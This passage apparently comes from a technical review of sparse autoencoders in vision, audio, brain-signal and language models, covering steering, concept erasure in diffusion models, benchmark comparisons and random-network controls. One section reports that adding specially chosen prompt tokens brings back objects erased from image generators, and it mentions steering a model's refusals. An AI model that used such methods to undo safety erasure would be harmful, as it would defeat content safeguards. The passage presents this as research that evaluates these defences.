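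Joseph and colleagues' work on misleading text is better evidence that CLIP uses the latents. If someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP may label it a tiger. They found latents that fired more strongly on photographs with added text, included others with similar directions, and set all 495 to zero. Accuracy on three collections of such photographs rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. It fell by only 0.7 percentage points on ordinary photographs, so the edit was selective. Setting a latent to zero is also a mild change, since most latents are zero most of the time.

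Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence that adds a learned token to CLIP's text input, reached 73%, 66% and 83% on the same collections. The SAE therefore performs about as well as the best earlier method. Using both gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

The gains were smaller when the researchers removed latents for blond hair so that CLIP would rely less on hair colour when classifying people as male or female. Accuracy for the group with the most errors rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. All the reported accuracies for this group are multiples of 1/180, so CLIP probably classified six more photographs correctly. Removing neurons instead of latents hardly helped.

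Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's image network, by changing one SAE latent in CLIP on every image patch and leaving the language model unchanged. They compared this with steering by the difference between average activations with and without a concept. When they tried to insert a concept, it appeared in 49% of answers with the SAE and 53% with the difference of averages. The answers still followed the prompt 86% of the time with the SAE and 66% with the difference of averages, but this gap could simply mean that the SAE edits were weaker.

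When used to suppress a concept, the SAE and the difference of averages each removed it about 64% of the time, but LLaVA still described unrelated images correctly in 81% of cases with the SAE and only 39% with the difference of averages. Since both methods removed the concept about equally often, weaker edits can't explain the SAE's advantage. The SAE's edits weren't always precise, however. A latent for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, and some latents with consistent images had no clear effect on the answers.

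### Erasing objects from generated images

Larger edits can go wrong in image generators. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise step by step, and several groups have used SAEs to stop such models from drawing particular objects. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests four of these methods on 20 kinds of object. It also tests an alternative that uses the SAE only to find the patches containing the object, then replaces those patches and their neighbours with other patches from the same layer and image.

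| SAE | Artifacts, steering | Artifacts, replacing patches | Object erased, steering | Object erased, replacing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Artifacts such as grey blobs appeared in 1% to 2% of unedited images. An image-reading language model produced these figures and probably underestimated the damage. On a sample of 150 images, 18 people found artifacts in 91% of the images steered with SAEmnesia and none of the unedited ones. The automated judge detected artifacts in 40% of the steered images and 10% of the unedited ones.

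The artifacts come from activations unlike any that the diffusion model normally produces. SAeUron and SAEmnesia multiply an object's latents by a negative number, which gives the latents values that the SAE never produces. The other two methods shift the activations along the object's direction. Unedited activations had lengths of around 100, but some steered ones reached 1,000. At typical steering strengths, 45% to 100% of steered activations had lengths outside the original distribution.

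The latents were still good detectors, since replacing patches worked, but they did not detect all the information about an object. When Cassano and colleagues used SAeUron's latents and replaced only the patches where those latents fired, they erased 49% of objects instead of 85%. Weak steering also left objects in place, perhaps because other latents, the reconstruction error or other layers carried the same information. Adding a few specially chosen tokens to the prompt brought many erased objects back. The share that stayed erased fell from 85% to 28% for patch replacement with SAeUron, and from 84% to 34% for steering.

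Detection is also useful for checking erasure methods. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses a fixed SAE from the original diffusion model to compare how the SAE's latents respond before and after another method removes a concept.

### Brain signals and cells

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three networks for EEG, the brain's electrical activity as recorded from the scalp. They could not change some concepts without changing others.

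Adding one concept's direction to an activation also changes the readout of another concept if their directions overlap. For example, if two concepts have unit directions $w_a$ and $w_b$ with a cosine of 0.6, adding $w_a$ raises the readout of the first by 1 and of the second by 0.6. Adding $w_a - 0.6\,w_b$ instead raises the first by 0.64 and leaves the second unchanged. A combination of directions may therefore separate two concepts that single latents cannot, although later layers may not respond well to it.

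The SAE itself can also mix concepts if it has too few latents to give each concept its own. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) calls a latent entangled if it responds to several groups of concepts, such as sleep stage and age. It applies this test to SAEs from one to 64 times the network's width. If entangled latents were rarer in the wider SAEs, some of the mixing would come from the SAE rather than the network.

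Researchers can also study latents by editing the recordings themselves, as *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) does with signal processing in a case study of EEG. A latent that responds to an edit may be responding only to the edit's size, which researchers can check by making an unrelated edit of the same size.

Networks for single-cell data provide a more encouraging example. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that changing the autoencoder's latents reduced unwanted differences due to how the data were collected, while preserving the main biological signal.

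### The same tests in language models

SAEs have trouble steering language models too. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model rated whether the answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall rating runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three is poor. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

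| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

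The concepts came from the SAEs' own published labels, which should have given the SAEs an advantage. Those labels caused much of the SAEs' poor detection, since choosing a latent with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. That score is still barely better than counting words, and choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE. If the directions of two features, $w_a$ and $w_b$, overlap, a probe for the first feature must not respond to the second, so its direction is something like $w_a - 0.6\,w_b$. The network represents the first feature by adding $w_a$, which in this example has a cosine of 0.8 with the probe's direction. With many overlapping features, the two can differ much more. Adding the probe's direction therefore changes the activation in a way that the feature never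 does. Correlated noise has the same effect as overlapping features, so the gap between detection and steering is not a sign of superposition.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from Gemma's SAEs by choosing latents more carefully. They searched for latents whose activity on questions from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites matched the tags users had given their posts. They kept the 50 best pairs of latents and tags for each site and adjusted the steering strength for every pair. For several sites, steering was about as good as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting. Because they kept only concepts for which they had found a good latent, their results show that SAEs contain some latents that steer well, but not that an SAE has one for any concept a user might need.

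Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and describe a gap between how interpretable latents are and how useful they are for steering. They also found that SAEs with few active latents steered no better than those with many. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures interpretability and usefulness for steering separately for image networks.

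The gap between detecting and steering appears in language models, in LLaVA and in image generators. Strong edits also cause damage in all three. Cassano and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues in which steering a language model's refusals harmed its performance on unrelated tasks, whichever latents they changed. In audio, strong steering stopped Whisper from falsely detecting speech but ruined its transcriptions. Negative values cause difficulty for both language and images. Mayne and colleagues found that useful steering in language models often requires negative amounts of a feature, which SAE latents cannot represent. The erasure methods for images had problems when they forced latents below zero.

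SAEs beat the difference of averages in the vision-language model LLaVA but lost to it in *AxBench*, which tested language models. This may be because Pach and colleagues described each latent by the images that activated it, whereas Wu and colleagues relied on short written labels that could be wrong. A fair comparison would use the same kind of description for both.

Classification results for images are also less one-sided than for text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* compares linear classifiers trained on SAE latents with ones trained on the original embeddings. For DINOv2, using latents raised accuracy from 83.2% to 83.8% on ImageNet photographs and from 58.2% to 61.8% on deliberately difficult photographs, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on drawings, sculptures and other artistic depictions. CLIP's results were also mixed, and for a ResNet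 the latents were worse on all five test sets. Because these classifiers used every latent at once, their results show that the SAE preserved useful information, but don't show that single latents correspond to single concepts.

### Untrained networks and random directions

An SAE can produce readable latents even when the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and concluded that automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish these models from trained ones.

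Images could produce the same result. A vision transformer first multiplies the pixels $x$ of each patch by a matrix $W$. If the patch is a sparse sum of edges $\phi_i$ with amounts $a_i$, then

$$Wx = \sum_i a_i\,(W\phi_i)$$

so the activation is also a sparse sum, with one direction for each edge. This is true even if $W$ is random. If there are more edge elements than dimensions, their directions must overlap as well. An SAE could then find edge detectors in an untrained image network, and they would describe the photographs rather than anything the network had learned. The same argument applies to audio networks that begin with a linear filter on the waveform. In text, a random network still gives each token its own vector, so a latent can respond to a single word.

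The cluster directions that Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues studied also scored higher than neurons in untrained image networks. More abstract latents are harder to explain by pixel similarity, because images of different whale species have few pixel patterns in common. To test this, researchers could train SAEs in the same way on trained and untrained copies of an image or audio network and compare the latents that respond to broad categories.

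A different control leaves the network unchanged but keeps the SAE's decoder directions close to their random starting values. In a test cited by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that such SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones. In 768 dimensions, even the closest of 49,152 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature direction. But the encoder still learns when each latent should fire, so a latent can respond mainly to whales even if its decoder direction is almost unrelated to them. A test of labels depends only on when the latent fires, so it would not detect this mismatch.

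Image latents clearly do better than random vectors on a simpler test. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* tests whether a latent responds to every ImageNet class in a category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to nothing outside it. Across the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model, 479 of 491,520 latents covered more than 99% of their category, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the 61,440 original dimensions. The successful latents are only 0.1% of the total, however, and some of them probably respond to a single class, which automatically counts as complete coverage.

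Random directions are the natural comparison for steering, but the MusicGen listening test compared unselected random directions with latents that had been selected for steerability. A stricter test would select the best random directions in the same way.

### Different starts, different dictionaries

SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose that reports this for language models. Many latents for the audio network HuBERT and the image network SigLIP2 also did not recur when researchers trained another SAE. *Position* (2025) argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistency between SAEs.

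Some disagreement between SAEs is harmless. Suppose a network represents orientation as a circle. One SAE covers the circle with eight latents that each fire over 45 degrees, and a second uses the same arrangement rotated by 22.5 degrees. Both describe the circle equally well, but matching latents would fire together on only a third of the inputs that activate either one, so the two dictionaries would fail the standard that Aparin and colleagues used for HuBERT. Block-sparse featurizers should avoid this kind of disagreement because they represent the whole circle with one block.

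Archetypal SAEs, the kind that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2, address instability by making each direction a weighted average of real activations:

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

Here the rows of $D$ are the latents' directions, the rows of $A$ are activations or cluster centres, and training adjusts only the weights in $W$. An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere that slightly lowers its loss, even far from any real activation.

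The restriction can still allow nearly pure feature directions, even though every activation contains many features, because averaging weakens the features that vary between activations. If an activation is the sum of 50 equally strong features along random directions, its cosine with each of them is only about 0.14. The average of 1,000 such activations that share one feature and otherwise have nothing in common has a cosine of about 0.98 with that feature. But if baseball players almost always appear on grass, nearly every average that contains the players will contain the grass too.

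An archetypal SAE can return the same mixture of two features on every run. Consistent results are easy to get even from methods that aren't designed to find features. Principal components, for instance, are the same on every run, although they are often mixtures of many features.
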